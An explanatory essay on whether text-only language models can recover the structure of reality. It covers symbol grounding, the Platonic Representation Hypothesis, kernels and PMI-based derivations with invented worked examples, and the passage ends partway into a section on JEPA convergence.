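# Can language prediction alone recover the structure of reality?

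## What does it mean for a text-only model to represent the world without grounding?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's parameters, to improve its predictions on a very large collection of writing. A text-only model is a language model whose training data contains no images, sound or sensor readings. It has processed millions of sentences that mention dogs, but no photograph or recording of one. Researchers in machine learning and philosophy disagree about how much of the world such a model can represent, and about whether its words are about anything.

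In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different data, and on different modalities (kinds of data, such as text, images or sound), converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Isola told Quanta Magazine that this happens because language models and vision models are "both shadows of the same world" (*Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026). But there is an older objection, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, that relations among symbols do not seem enough to give any of the symbols a meaning.

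### Prediction, vectors and kernels

A text-only model is trained to predict the next token, which can be a word, a fragment such as "-ing", or a punctuation mark. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and uses the vectors of the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The learning procedure compares those probabilities with the token the writer actually used, then changes the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable. This is repeated over hundreds of billions of words, without anyone supplying the meaning of a word.

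The vector that a model assigns to an input, whether a word, a caption or a picture, is the model's representation (or embedding) of that input. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, explain embeddings with the words "cat", "kitten" and "truck", and the same three words will do to show how researchers compare two models. Real vectors have thousands of entries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses only two, and assigns (0.8, 0.6) to "cat", (0.6, 0.8) to "kitten" and (0.8, −0.6) to "truck". To find how similar two vectors are, multiply their matching entries and add the results. This is the dot product, and for "cat" and "kitten" it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The table of all such values is the model's kernel:

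| | cat | kitten | truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 1 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| **kitten** | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| **truck** | 0.28 | 0 | 1 |

Another model might assign (−0.6, 0.8) to "cat", (−0.8, 0.6) to "kitten" and (0.6, 0.8) to "truck". These vectors are the old ones rotated by ninety degrees, so their kernel is exactly the table above, even though the two sets look unrelated entry by entry. This is why researchers compare kernels and not the vectors themselves. The other model could also be a vision model that processes photographs of a cat, a kitten and a truck. Its vectors might have many more entries, but its kernel would still have three rows and three columns. The table contains so little that, without the labels, no one could tell from the numbers that the top row is about cats.

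Next-token prediction pulls the vectors for "cat" and "kitten" together because the two words appear in similar contexts. Sentences about either tend to go on to mention fur, milk or the vet, so a model that treats the two words alike will predict both kinds of sentence well. Linguists had the underlying idea long before such models existed. J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." The University of Virginia's *What Large Language Models Know* quotes Zellig Harris's claim from the 1950s that a description of a language by the distribution of its elements "is complete without intrusion of other features such as history or meaning".

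Harris was talking about how to describe a language. Extending his idea to learning about the world requires a further premise, which Ramidi and Scharp take from the philosopher Anders Søgaard: words that people use together tend to refer to things that people encounter together. Someone who describes a hike, for example, is likely to write "mountain", "trail" and "camping". If the premise holds widely, the statistics of text partly reflect which things occur together in the world. They can also mislead, since "hot" and "cold" share most of their contexts though they mean opposite things.

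### Five senses of grounding

Grounding is whatever connects a representation to the things it is about. Researchers use the word for several different connections, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

- *Referential grounding* connects a representation to something in the world. The word "Paris" is about the city of Paris, and so is a map of it.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects a word to sensory or motor representations within the same system, as "football" might connect to the look of a pitch and the movement of a kick.
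- *Relational grounding* connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male".
- *Communicative grounding* is the work that two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing, for instance by asking each other to rephrase.
- *Epistemic grounding* connects expressions to a store of facts. The 1970s medical program MYCIN had it in this sense, because it checked a patient's symptoms against stored rules about blood infections.

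A text-only model lacks sensorimotor grounding because it has no sensory representations for words to connect to. It has relational grounding almost by construction. Epistemic grounding is a matter of degree. Developers can attach a database to a model, and some researchers regard the model's parameters as a kind of knowledge base. Communicative grounding is harder to judge. During next-token training, the model has no partner with whom it can clear up a misunderstanding. A finished chatbot can ask what its user meant, but the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller tie meaning to communicative intent. On their view, asking would not be enough unless the chatbot had intentions of its own.

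The main dispute is over referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that none of the other four kinds of grounding can stand in for it, because each connects representations to other representations. Linking a system's vector for "dog" to a vector for dog pictures, for example, doesn't explain why either vector is about dogs. They also imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and does over a lifetime. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of such recordings would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could ask for, but it too would have learned only from data that people generated by interacting with the world. So adding a camera would not by itself solve the problem, and the lack of one is not in itself a reason to deny that a text-only model has referential grounding.

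On their account, reference requires a causal link to the thing, which may run through other people's testimony, and a history of learning or selection that gives the representation a function it can fail to perform. Next-token prediction provides only the function of producing the right token, and they doubt that this is enough in ordinary cases. They consider reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training in which people rank a model's answers partly for truthfulness, a better candidate. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, goes further, concluding that such models ground meanings and understand language. Many linguists and philosophers reject both conclusions.

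"Without grounding" means, at least, without any link to the senses. Whether it also means without reference is an open question. The word "representation" does not help answer it, because machine learning researchers use the word for a model's vectors, while philosophers usually reserve it for something that is about the world and can be wrong about it.

### Six claims that come apart

The question of whether language prediction recovers the structure of reality combines several questions. Ramidi and Scharp separate five theses, and the table adds a claim about reference.

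| Claim | Content | Presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared structure | Embeddings from different languages and modalities have a common structure | None of the others |
| Growing agreement | The common structure is increasing | Shared structure |
| Accuracy | The common structure matches the world | Shared structure |
| Growing accuracy | The match is getting better | Accuracy |
| Fundamentality | The common structure captures what is fundamental in reality | Accuracy |
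| Reference | A model's words are about particular things | None of the others |

Ramidi and Scharp defend shared structure, reject fundamentality and take no position on the three claims in between. They think Huh and colleagues hold all five without distinguishing them, and they use the name "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" only for fundamentality. That reading is open to question, because Plato's forms belong to a realm beyond the senses, while in Quanta Magazine's account of the hypothesis, the world outside the cave is just the real world that produces the data. A "shared statistical model of reality" must be accurate but need not be fundamental.

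Language and vision models might share some structure today without sharing more in ten years, and they might grow more alike without growing more accurate. Quanta Magazine notes that several models trained on the same data could converge because the stronger ones pick up more of that dataset's quirks. Ramidi and Scharp give the example of dragons, which models represent similarly across languages and in images even though dragons don't exist. The English word "dragon" has a vector near those for "serpent" and "monster", the Portuguese word has the same neighbours in Portuguese, and pictures of dragons sit near pictures of serpents.

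Models can also become more accurate without agreeing more. Suppose one year's language and vision models both classify whales as fish, and a later pair, with the same overall agreement score, both classify them as mammals. A structure can also be accurate without being fundamental. Ramidi and Scharp borrow an experiment from John Locke. If you warm one hand and chill the other, then put both into room-temperature water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the chilled one. A model could order "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" just as people experience them without capturing anything basic about heat.

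Reference and accuracy are independent of each other. A kernel recording the similarities among "cat", "kitten" and "truck" could be perfectly accurate, but without its labels it would fit any other three things with the same pattern of similarities. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that such structural matches are trivially easy to find, which is why they deny that a match alone makes a representation refer. People who thought whales were fish were wrong about whales, which was possible only because their word referred to whales. Measuring agreement between models therefore gives direct evidence about shared structure, but conclusions about accuracy also require an independent check against the world, and conclusions about reference require a philosophical argument.

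### How much of the world is in text?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, is a well-known optimist on this question. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". His reasoning starts from compression. A good predictor can store its training text in less space, and to do that really well it has to pick up whatever regularities produced the text. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Thompson's transcript of a public conversation with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Sutskever called text "a projection of the world". He gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page, where predicting the name well requires understanding the plot.

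The example shows what excellent prediction would require, but not that a given model achieves it, since a model may predict most tokens tolerably well by simpler methods. Sutskever also had some evidence. An early OpenAI network, trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, developed a single artificial neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. He also pointed out that text-only networks place red closer to orange than to blue. He said that visual information leaks into text slowly, but that a network can train on trillions of words, while a person encounters perhaps a billion in a lifetime. He declined to draw a sharp line between what text can and cannot teach, and spoke instead of an "exchange rate" between text and vision.

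In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun argue that more text cannot make up for a lack of grounding. In their view, every scheme of representation compresses some information well and loses the rest. Language represents discrete objects, properties and abstract relations well, but it is poor at conveying irregular shapes, motion, brushwork or the movements needed to surf a wave. People can still communicate because they already share a non-linguistic understanding of what they are talking about. A language model lacks this understanding and acquires "a small part of human knowledge through a tiny bottleneck". Browning and LeCun grant that the model gains some genuine understanding, but they consider it shallow, like that of a student who has picked up the jargon.

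Some of their examples are out of date. They wrote that a model could keep only about a paragraph in view and could explain long division without being able to do it, but neither is true of current systems. Their argument about compression does not depend on those examples, though, and LeCun still holds it. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April that human-like intelligence needs an approach other than language models. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he emphasizes action, saying that a system should be able to predict how an imagined intervention would change a given state of the world. A kernel records similarities, so even perfect agreement between a language model's kernel and a vision model's would not show that either model can make such predictions.

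Sutskever was more guarded in a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He still described training text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", but added that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Both sides accept that text is an incomplete record of the world. They disagree about whether the missing information is scarce in text or absent from it, which experiments can examine one domain at a time.

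### Which systems the evidence concerns

Few leading models are still text-only. GPT-4 could already read images when Sutskever and Huang spoke in 2023, as NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) noted, and the leading models of 2026 train on images as well as text. They also go through long stages of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers or actions. Sutskever told Patel in 2025, based on what people were posting on Twitter, that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than the original prediction stage. If one of these systems represents colour or space correctly, no one can tell how much of that came from predicting text.

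The experiments therefore use text-only models. They also use open ones, because researchers need access to the internal vectors and companies do not release those of their best systems. This isolates the effect of text, but these models are generally smaller and older than the leading ones. They are also not completely isolated from the senses, because people who could see wrote the text, which includes picture captions, colour codes and map coordinates. The equivalent precaution for vision models is to prefer those that learned from images alone. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, learned by matching images to their captions, so its agreement with a language model may come partly from the language in its training.

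## Why might models trained on different data arrive at the same representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) starts from one world, Z, and two kinds of data, images of it (X) and texts about it (Y). A cone next to a sphere can produce a pattern of pixels in a camera and can lead someone to write "a cone next to a sphere". Although pixels and letters have nothing in common, this image and this phrase have the same cause. A vision model's vectors capture regularities in X, and a language model's capture regularities in Y. If both sets of regularities come from Z, the two models could end up with the same kernel, even though neither has processed any of the other's data.

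The Platonic Representation Hypothesis grew out of meetings in early 2023, Quanta Magazine reports, when larger models clearly did better at many tasks but the reason was unclear. Researchers had already described an "Anna Karenina scenario", named after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, in which successful networks are all alike and each unsuccessful one is unsuccessful in its own way. The hypothesis adds that successful networks share a statistical model of the world behind their data. Huh and colleagues argue for it in a position paper, which describes three pressures that could make models converge and derives what they would converge to in an idealized world.

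### Three pressures

Training searches the functions a network can compute for one with low error on the data, and it usually favours some low-error functions over others. Huh and colleagues suggest that each part of this process could cause convergence: the tasks the network is trained on, the size of the set of functions it can compute, and the preference for some solutions over others.

The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer solutions work for all of them. A network that only has to separate photographs of cats from photographs of trucks can rely on fur, wheels or background colour. If it must also name breeds, judge distances and detect rain, most of these shortcuts fail. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. They count next-token prediction as training on many tasks, which makes sense because continuing a recipe, a court ruling and a proof requires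 different kinds of knowledge. The hypothesis assumes that the tasks all depend on the same features of the world, and that they constrain a network's internal vectors as well as its answers. Huh and colleagues accept that it does not cover narrow systems. A program that only keeps a car in its lane may do better with a shortcut that has little to do with reality.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the idea into a theorem. They measure a task's difficulty by how many units a layer needs for a good solution. They prove that if two networks have no redundant units and their final layers match up to a linear map (weighted sums of one network's entries give the other's), then their earlier layers also match unit by unit, except for a vanishingly rare set of parameter settings. The theorem compares networks that receive the same inputs, so it does not cover a text model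 and an image model, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks are free of redundancy. They also point out that copying one unit a hundred times adds no information but makes the dot products depend mostly on that unit. Hard tasks could therefore force two networks to use the same features and still leave them with quite different kernels.

The capacity hypothesis is that bigger models are more likely to share a representation because they come closer to the best one. Two small networks may both be unable to compute it, and will then learn different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to compute it, even if their designs differ. This only works if there is a single best representation, and if any model with nearly optimal predictions has nearly that representation.

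*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that good predictions do not guarantee that two models have similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues studied models, including standard language models, that compute the probability of each output from the dot product of a context vector and an output vector. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough to fill the space, then one model's vectors are a linear transformation of the other's. But the researchers also constructed pairs of models whose probabilities are as close as one likes, yet whose vectors are not even roughly linear transformations of each other. This is possible because a model that is almost certain a picture shows a cat makes nearly the same predictions whether the label nearest to "cat" is "dog"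 or "spaceship". In one series of pairs, the gap between the two models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the correlation between their vectors never rose above 0.001.

They found something similar in networks trained in the ordinary way to classify small photographs. Two runs with almost equal test errors arranged the categories differently, with trucks between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. On a simple artificial task, however, wider networks learned more similar representations. Size may therefore well promote agreement, but approaching the optimum is not enough to explain it.

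A model with billions of parameters could fit the same data in many elaborate ways, so Huh and colleagues need a further pressure. They propose that deep networks are biased toward simple fits, and that the bias grows with size. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) summarizes some of the evidence for a bias toward simplicity, including experiments in which even untrained networks with random parameters favoured simple functions of yes-or-no inputs. To get from this bias to a shared model of the world, one must also assume that what counts as simple is the same for different networks, and that the world is simple enough for the simple fit to be the right one.

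Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, give a reason to doubt that models converge on the same representation. They compared small networks that take the position of a pixel and output its colour, so each network draws a single picture. One network, which drew a skull, had evolved in an open-ended search called Picbreeder. They used gradient descent, the standard training method, to train another to draw the same skull. The evolved network built the picture from fairly orderly, reusable parts, whereas the trained one split single concepts into redundant pieces and tangled them with unrelated ones. This is a toy case, and because the two networks came from different search methods, it does not show that two conventionally trained language models would diverge. But the trained network has the kind of redundancy that Yamins and Nayebi's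 theorem excludes.

Convergence may instead come from the training algorithm, which is not on the list. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) analyses a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. Such a network has infinitely many perfect solutions, because you can insert any invertible matrix after one layer and its inverse before the next without changing the output, even though the kernel in between changes. Almost none of these solutions align with those of a second network. But stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters using small random samples of the data, behaves as if it also penalized large adjustments, and this penalty singles out solutions that do align. The kernels then agree perfectly, up to scale, even if one network receives a scrambled version of the other's input, as long as the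 scrambling loses no information.

All the perfect solutions compute the same function, so Ziyin and Chuang conclude that capacity, simplicity and the number of tasks don't explain which one a network learns. They also list ways to break the agreement between networks. One is weight decay, a routine penalty on large parameters, which Huh and colleagues had named as a possible source of the helpful bias toward simplicity. Another is to transform one network's prediction targets. This makes the result harder to apply to language and vision, because a language model predicts tokens and a vision model usually predicts something else.

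Developers' choices may also cause some of the convergence. Huh and colleagues concede that developers often aim for human-like systems and prefer designs that run well on the available hardware. Similar designs could produce similar vectors, in which case the similarity would be weak evidence about the structure of the world.

### From co-occurrence to a kernel

None of these pressures determines what the shared representation would contain. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) treats the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but reports that there is no consensus on which "Platonic object" the models are converging to. Huh and colleagues derive one candidate but stress that different assumptions could lead to others.

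"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" describes an idealized world as a sequence of discrete events drawn from an unknown probability distribution. Each method of observation turns events into records, such as images, sounds or words. With a given method, an event always produces the same record, and no two events share a record.

Consider all pairs of moments no further apart than a chosen window of time, say an hour. Let P(a, b) be the share of these pairs in which event a occurs at the first moment and event b at the second. Each pair is counted in both orders, so P(a, b) equals P(b, a). Let P(a) be the overall share of moments at which a occurs. If a and b were independent, P(a, b) would equal P(a) × P(b).

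A contrastive learner is a model that learns to tell true pairs from random ones. True pairs come from within the window, while the two members of a random pair come from anywhere in the record, independently of each other. Suppose that a fraction p of the training pairs are true. Then the pair (a, b) turns up as a true pair with probability p × P(a, b), and as a random pair with probability (1 − p) × P(a) × P(b). The best possible judgement about the pair is the ratio of these two numbers, the odds that it is true. Taking the logarithm splits the odds into two parts:

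log odds = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + log [ p / (1 − p) ]

The first part is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of a and b. It is the logarithm of how often the two events occur together divided by how often they would by chance. PMI is positive when they occur together more often than by chance, zero when they are unrelated and negative when they occur together less often. The second part depends only on the mixture of training pairs, so it is a constant, c.

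The learner cannot simply store a number for every pair. It has to assign a vector f(a) to each observation, and its estimate of the log odds is the dot product of two such vectors. If training succeeds completely, then

f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

The left side is an entry in the model's kernel, so a perfect contrastive learner's kernel is the table of PMI values plus a constant.

In another common version of the task, the learner picks the true partner of a from a set of candidates. Adding the same number to every candidate's score does not change the choice, so the task alone would allow a different offset for each a. But the offset must be the same for every a, because f(a) · f(b) and PMI are both symmetric in a and b. Contrastive models such as SimCLR, for images, and SimCSE, for sentences, have objectives of this general kind.

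*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) established the core of this result for text a decade earlier. It showed that a popular method for learning word vectors implicitly factorizes a table of PMI values, shifted by a constant. The table pairs words with contexts, and the two have separate sets of vectors, whereas Huh and colleagues use the same function for both members of a pair.

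What Huh and colleagues add is the step to a second modality. Because observation is one-to-one, the image of a and the image of b occur together exactly as often as the events themselves do, and so do the words for them. None of the probabilities change, so neither do the PMI values:

f_image(a) · f_image(b) − c_image = PMI(a, b) = f_text(a) · f_text(b) − c_text

The two models have the same kernel, up to a constant, and it is a table of facts about the events.

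### A world with three events

Suppose a place has only three kinds of weather: rain (A), wind (B) and sun (C). A diarist writes down one word for each, and a photographer has one picture of each. The invented numbers below give each combination's share of the true pairs. When the two events differ, the share applies to each order separately, so 0.10 of the pairs are rain then wind and another 0.10 are wind then rain. Adding up the shares for each event gives 0.33 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.34 for C.

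| Events | Words | Pictures | True pairs | Expected by chance | PMI | PMI + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | rain, rain | 1, 1 | 0.20 | 0.109 | 0.61 | 1.61 |
| A, B | rain, wind | 1, 2 | 0.10 | 0.109 | −0.09 | 0.91 |
| A, C | rain, sun | 1, 3 | 0.03 | 0.112 | −1.32 | −0.32 |
| B, B | wind, wind | 2, 2 | 0.20 | 0.109 | 0.61 | 1.61 |
| B, C | wind, sun | 2, 3 | 0.03 | 0.112 | −1.32 | −0.32 |
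| C, C | sun, sun | 3, 3 | 0.28 | 0.116 | 0.88 | 1.88 |

For rain with rain, the chance value is 0.33 × 0.33, or about 0.109. The true value of 0.20 is 1.84 times as large, and the natural logarithm of 1.84 is 0.61. Rain and sun occur together only about a quarter as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm of that ratio is −1.32.

The words and pictures serve only as labels, so the numbers in the table don't depend on them. A model trained on the diary could assign (1.27, 0, 0) to "rain", (0.72, 1.05, 0) to "wind" and (−0.25, −0.13, 1.34) to "sun". The dot products of these vectors give the last column of the table, to within rounding. A model trained on the photographs could assign the same numbers in reverse order, such as (0, 0, 1.27) to the picture of rain. Its vectors would be different, but its kernel would be the same. This holds only if the records distinguish the events,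 which the diary would not do if the diarist wrote "bad weather" for both rain and wind.

The 1 is added because no vectors have the original PMI values as their dot products. The nine dot products among three vectors, counting both orders and each vector with itself, sum to the squared length of the vectors' sum, which can't be negative. The nine PMI values sum to about −3.35. Adding 1 to each raises the total to about 5.65, and the vectors above have these new values as their dot products. In the true-or-random version of the task, the added constant is log [p / (1 − p)], which equals 1 when about 73 per cent of the training pairs are true.

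In some worlds, no added constant can turn the PMI values into dot products between vectors. One example is a clock that mostly alternates between tick and tock, so that tick-tick and tock-tock each make up 0.1 of the pairs, while tick-tock and tock-tick each make up 0.4. The PMI is −0.92 for each sound with itself and 0.47 for tick with tock. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of each vector's dot product with itself, minus twice their dot product with each other. Any constant cancels out of this calculation, which gives about −2.8, but a squared distance can't be negative. The result therefore needs a world in which events tend to recur close to themselves. Huh and colleagues call such a world smooth and prove that enough smoothness guarantees suitable vectors. They acknowledge that their condition is "somewhat strict". In the weather example, it would require each kind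 of weather to recur near itself more than ten times as often as chance, but rain does so only 1.84 times as often.

Vectors must also have enough entries. The weather table, with its constant of 1, needs three. *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) likewise identifies PMI as the ideal target of contrastive training, and treats the number of entries as a limit on how well dot products can represent it. A real model's vectors have thousands of entries, but the model encounters far more distinct situations than that, so it can only approximate the table. It can still come close in small domains. When Huh and colleagues computed PMI for the colours of nearby pixels in photographs, they recovered roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive. They also recovered roughly this arrangement from language models.

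### What "reality" means in this result

The derivation uses no information about the world except the table of pairs, so we can't learn from the result what rain is made of or why it falls. The table also doesn't record the order of events, since a pair counts the same in either order. If lightning always came before thunder, the table would show that they occur together but not which comes first.

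A table of how often pairs of events occur together also leaves out anything that involves more than two events at once. Suppose three friends each visit a café on half of all days, independently of one another. Any two of them are there together on a quarter of days, and all three on an eighth. In another town, three friends visit a café at the same individual and pairwise rates, but the number of them there is always even, so all three are never there together. The table would be identical for the two towns.

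Huh and colleagues write that an event can be thought of as the state of the world at a certain time, or as "any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning". In a footnote they suggest that the second reading may be closer to Plato, since some scholars hold that his allegory of the cave rejects any true state of the world. The joint distribution of the indices would then itself be the Platonic reality. On this reading dragons qualify as events as much as whales do, provided that writers and illustrators show them alongside the same things.

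Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, distinguish a modest version of the hypothesis from an ambitious one. The modest version is that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. The ambitious version is that they increasingly recover the structure of reality itself. They see signs of the ambitious version in Huh and colleagues' comparison of their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories progressively reveal how the world is. Landau and Keren argue that agreement between models does not by itself support the ambitious version.

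The derivation supports only the modest version. Within the idealized world, it shows that the representations are accurate as well as shared in structure, because the common kernel matches the true pair statistics of the events. But it assumes that a single Z lies behind both kinds of data, so it cannot be evidence that one exists. It also gives no reason to think that pair statistics are what is fundamental about Z.

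### What the hypothesis predicts

If the pressures work as proposed, the representations of language and vision models should become more aligned as either kind of model becomes more capable, even if no one trains them to match. Quanta Magazine notes that such alignment is stronger evidence of a shared world than alignment between models trained on the same data. Huh and colleagues did find that alignment rose with capability, although their highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. The derivation also predicts, more strictly, that the kernels should match number for number. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found robust convergence in which items are near each other, but much weaker convergence in the exact distances.

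The hypothesis also implies that translation between modalities is possible without paired data. If two models have the same kernel, one could in principle match their items by comparing the tables, without any captioned images. In the weather example, sun is easy to match because it alone has 1.88 on the diagonal. But rain and wind have the same pattern of entries, so we can't tell from the tables which of their pictures goes with which word. Matching without pairs therefore requires a shared kernel without such symmetries.

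Huh and colleagues infer that training data should be useful across modalities, so anyone who wants the best language model should train it on images too. They cite an OpenAI report that training on images improved performance on text. Like Sutskever, they imagine an exchange rate between pixels and words as training data. If larger models approach an accurate model of the world, they should also make fewer false statements, but only if the training data are diverse enough and lose little information about the world.

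Finally, Huh and colleagues expect a language model to achieve "some notion of grounding in the visual domain" without any cross-modal data. A text-only model still could not process a photograph, but they compare its situation to a question that William Molyneux posed in 1688: could a person born blind, on gaining sight, tell shapes apart by vision alone? They suggest that the person could not do so at once, but could easily connect sights to familiar shapes after some visual experience. They cite studies in which children born blind learned this quickly after gaining sight. Similarly, a language model's vectors would already have the right arrangement, so paired data would only make it faster to connect them to images, and a few examples would be enough. This would make what Coelho Mollo and Millière call sensorimotor grounding easy to add, but it would not settle whether the model's words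 had referred to anything before.

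## Does the argument still hold for next-token prediction and incomplete descriptions?

The derivation of the PMI kernel makes two simplifying assumptions. It assumes a contrastive learner, which distinguishes true pairs from random ones, but language models predict the next token. It also assumes that every event has its own record, but a caption omits most of what a photograph shows. If the result depends on either assumption, it can't explain why real language and vision models agree.

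### Descriptions that leave something out

Huh and colleagues raise the problem of incomplete descriptions themselves. They ask whether language can describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from an anonymous reviewer. They accept that two models cannot reach the same representation from fundamentally different information. They propose that the model with the poorer data will align with the other only up to a limit, which depends on each model's capacity and on the mutual information between the two kinds of data, meaning how much one reduces uncertainty about the other. They leave open whether this limit matters in practice. In a first test, more detailed captions aligned better with images. But CLIP still does well on many purely visual tasks, even though its training rewards only what images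 and captions have in common.

The weather example shows how losing a distinction changes the kernel. Suppose the diarist writes "bad weather" (W) for both rain and wind, while the photographer still has a separate picture of each. The share of pairs that match W with itself is the sum of the shares for rain with rain, wind with wind, and rain with wind in both orders, or 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.60. By chance, that share would be 0.66 × 0.66, or about 0.436. The logarithm of the ratio of 0.60 to 0.436 is 0.32.

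| Words | True pairs | Expected by chance | PMI in the diary | PMI in the photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, W | 0.60 | 0.436 | 0.32 | 0.61 (rain, rain and wind, wind); −0.09 (rain, wind) |
| W, sun | 0.06 | 0.224 | −1.32 | −1.32 (rain, sun and wind, sun) |
| sun, sun | 0.28 | 0.116 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The diary's kernel separates bad weather from sun but not rain from wind, so it keeps only the coarse structure. A vision model can place one rainy day closer to another rainy day than to a windy one, but a model trained on this diary cannot.

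The coarse contrast survives intact because rain and wind have the same relation to sun. A diarist could instead use one word for rain and sun and another for wind. The PMI between those two words would be −0.53, replacing the photographs' values of −0.09 for rain with wind and −1.32 for sun with wind, so this diary would blur the main contrast as well. Yet the two diaries have almost the same mutual information with the photographs, 0.92 and 0.91 bits out of a possible 1.58. How much of the kernel survives therefore depends on which distinctions the words preserve, as well as on the amount of shared information. Ordinary vocabulary is more like the first diary than the second.

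Other theories of convergence don't remove the problem. The proof that deep linear networks agree perfectly, which first appeared in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), also assumes that no information is lost. Ziyin and Chuang point out that agreement breaks down if each network's input has features that the other's lacks and the prediction targets depend on those features. They leave partial agreement to future work.

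*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* addresses partial agreement. It models an object's vector as a weighted sum of directions, one for each of the object's attributes, plus noise. Each object has only a few attributes and the directions are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of two vectors depends mainly on how many attributes the objects share. Two good models will then give an object roughly the same close neighbours, even if they weight the attributes differently and so produce different exact distances. This would explain why You and colleagues found more convergence in neighbours than in distances. The theory also treats rare items as noisier, which fits the finding that alignment between language models and text-embedding models was higher for frequent words. However, it assumes that an object's attributes are the same for every model, which is false when a photograph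 shows rain and its caption mentions only bad weather. It also doesn't derive the attributes from next-token prediction.

### From contrastive learning to next-token prediction

To extend their argument to models that predict, Huh and colleagues cite a result by Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. It concerns the kind of model that Nielsen and colleagues studied, which includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the proof shows why identical probabilities force two such models to match up to a linear transformation. Let f(x) be the vector for the text so far and g(y) the vector for a possible next token, so that the token's score is their dot product. Comparing two candidate tokens, a and b, gives

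log [ P(a | x) / P(b | x) ] = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b))

If two models assign the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both, and so is the right side. A vector with a thousand entries has a thousand unknowns, and a thousand suitably varied pairs of tokens give enough equations to solve for them. Solving them gives one model's f(x) as a fixed linear transformation of the other's.

A linear transformation preserves less than a rotation does, because it can stretch the space. For example, we can divide the second entry of each of the invented vectors for "cat" (0.8, 0.6), "kitten" (0.6, 0.8) and "truck" (0.8, −0.6) by ten. If we also multiply the second entries of the model's output vectors by ten, its predictions stay exactly the same. But the dot product of "cat" and "kitten" is now 0.48, while that of "cat" and "truck" is 0.64, so by this measure "cat" is now closer to "truck" than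 to "kitten". Perfect prediction therefore does not determine the kernel. Roeder and colleagues also compare models of the same data, so their theorem gives no reason to expect a language model to match a vision model.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analyze next-token prediction directly in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*. They generate artificial languages from a tree of rules. A hidden symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on for four levels, producing a sixteen-token sentence. Two languages share the upper rules but have different lower rules and vocabularies, so a sentence and its translation have the same upper tree but different words. The best possible predictor works up the tree from the tokens so far, estimating the hidden symbols at each level, then works back down to predict the next token. The two languages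 share only the upper part of this calculation.

Small language models trained on these sentences behaved much as the theory predicts. Their vectors for a sentence and its translation were most similar in the middle layers, and the similarity was greater when the languages shared more levels. Doshi and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a separate model on each language. The similarity was never complete, because predicting the next word requires details of the surface wording.

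This is the closest theory to the case of a text-only model, but it assumes that the upper levels are shared, and it applies to images only by analogy. A complete sentence in these languages also determines its whole tree, whereas a caption leaves out some of the information in its image.

### A theorem about training pairs

Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun's *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves convergence across modalities for a different kind of learner, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA trains on pairs of inputs that the training procedure treats as belonging together, and it learns to give both inputs similar vectors. It could do this trivially by giving every input the same vector, so a second term in the objective keeps the vectors spread out.

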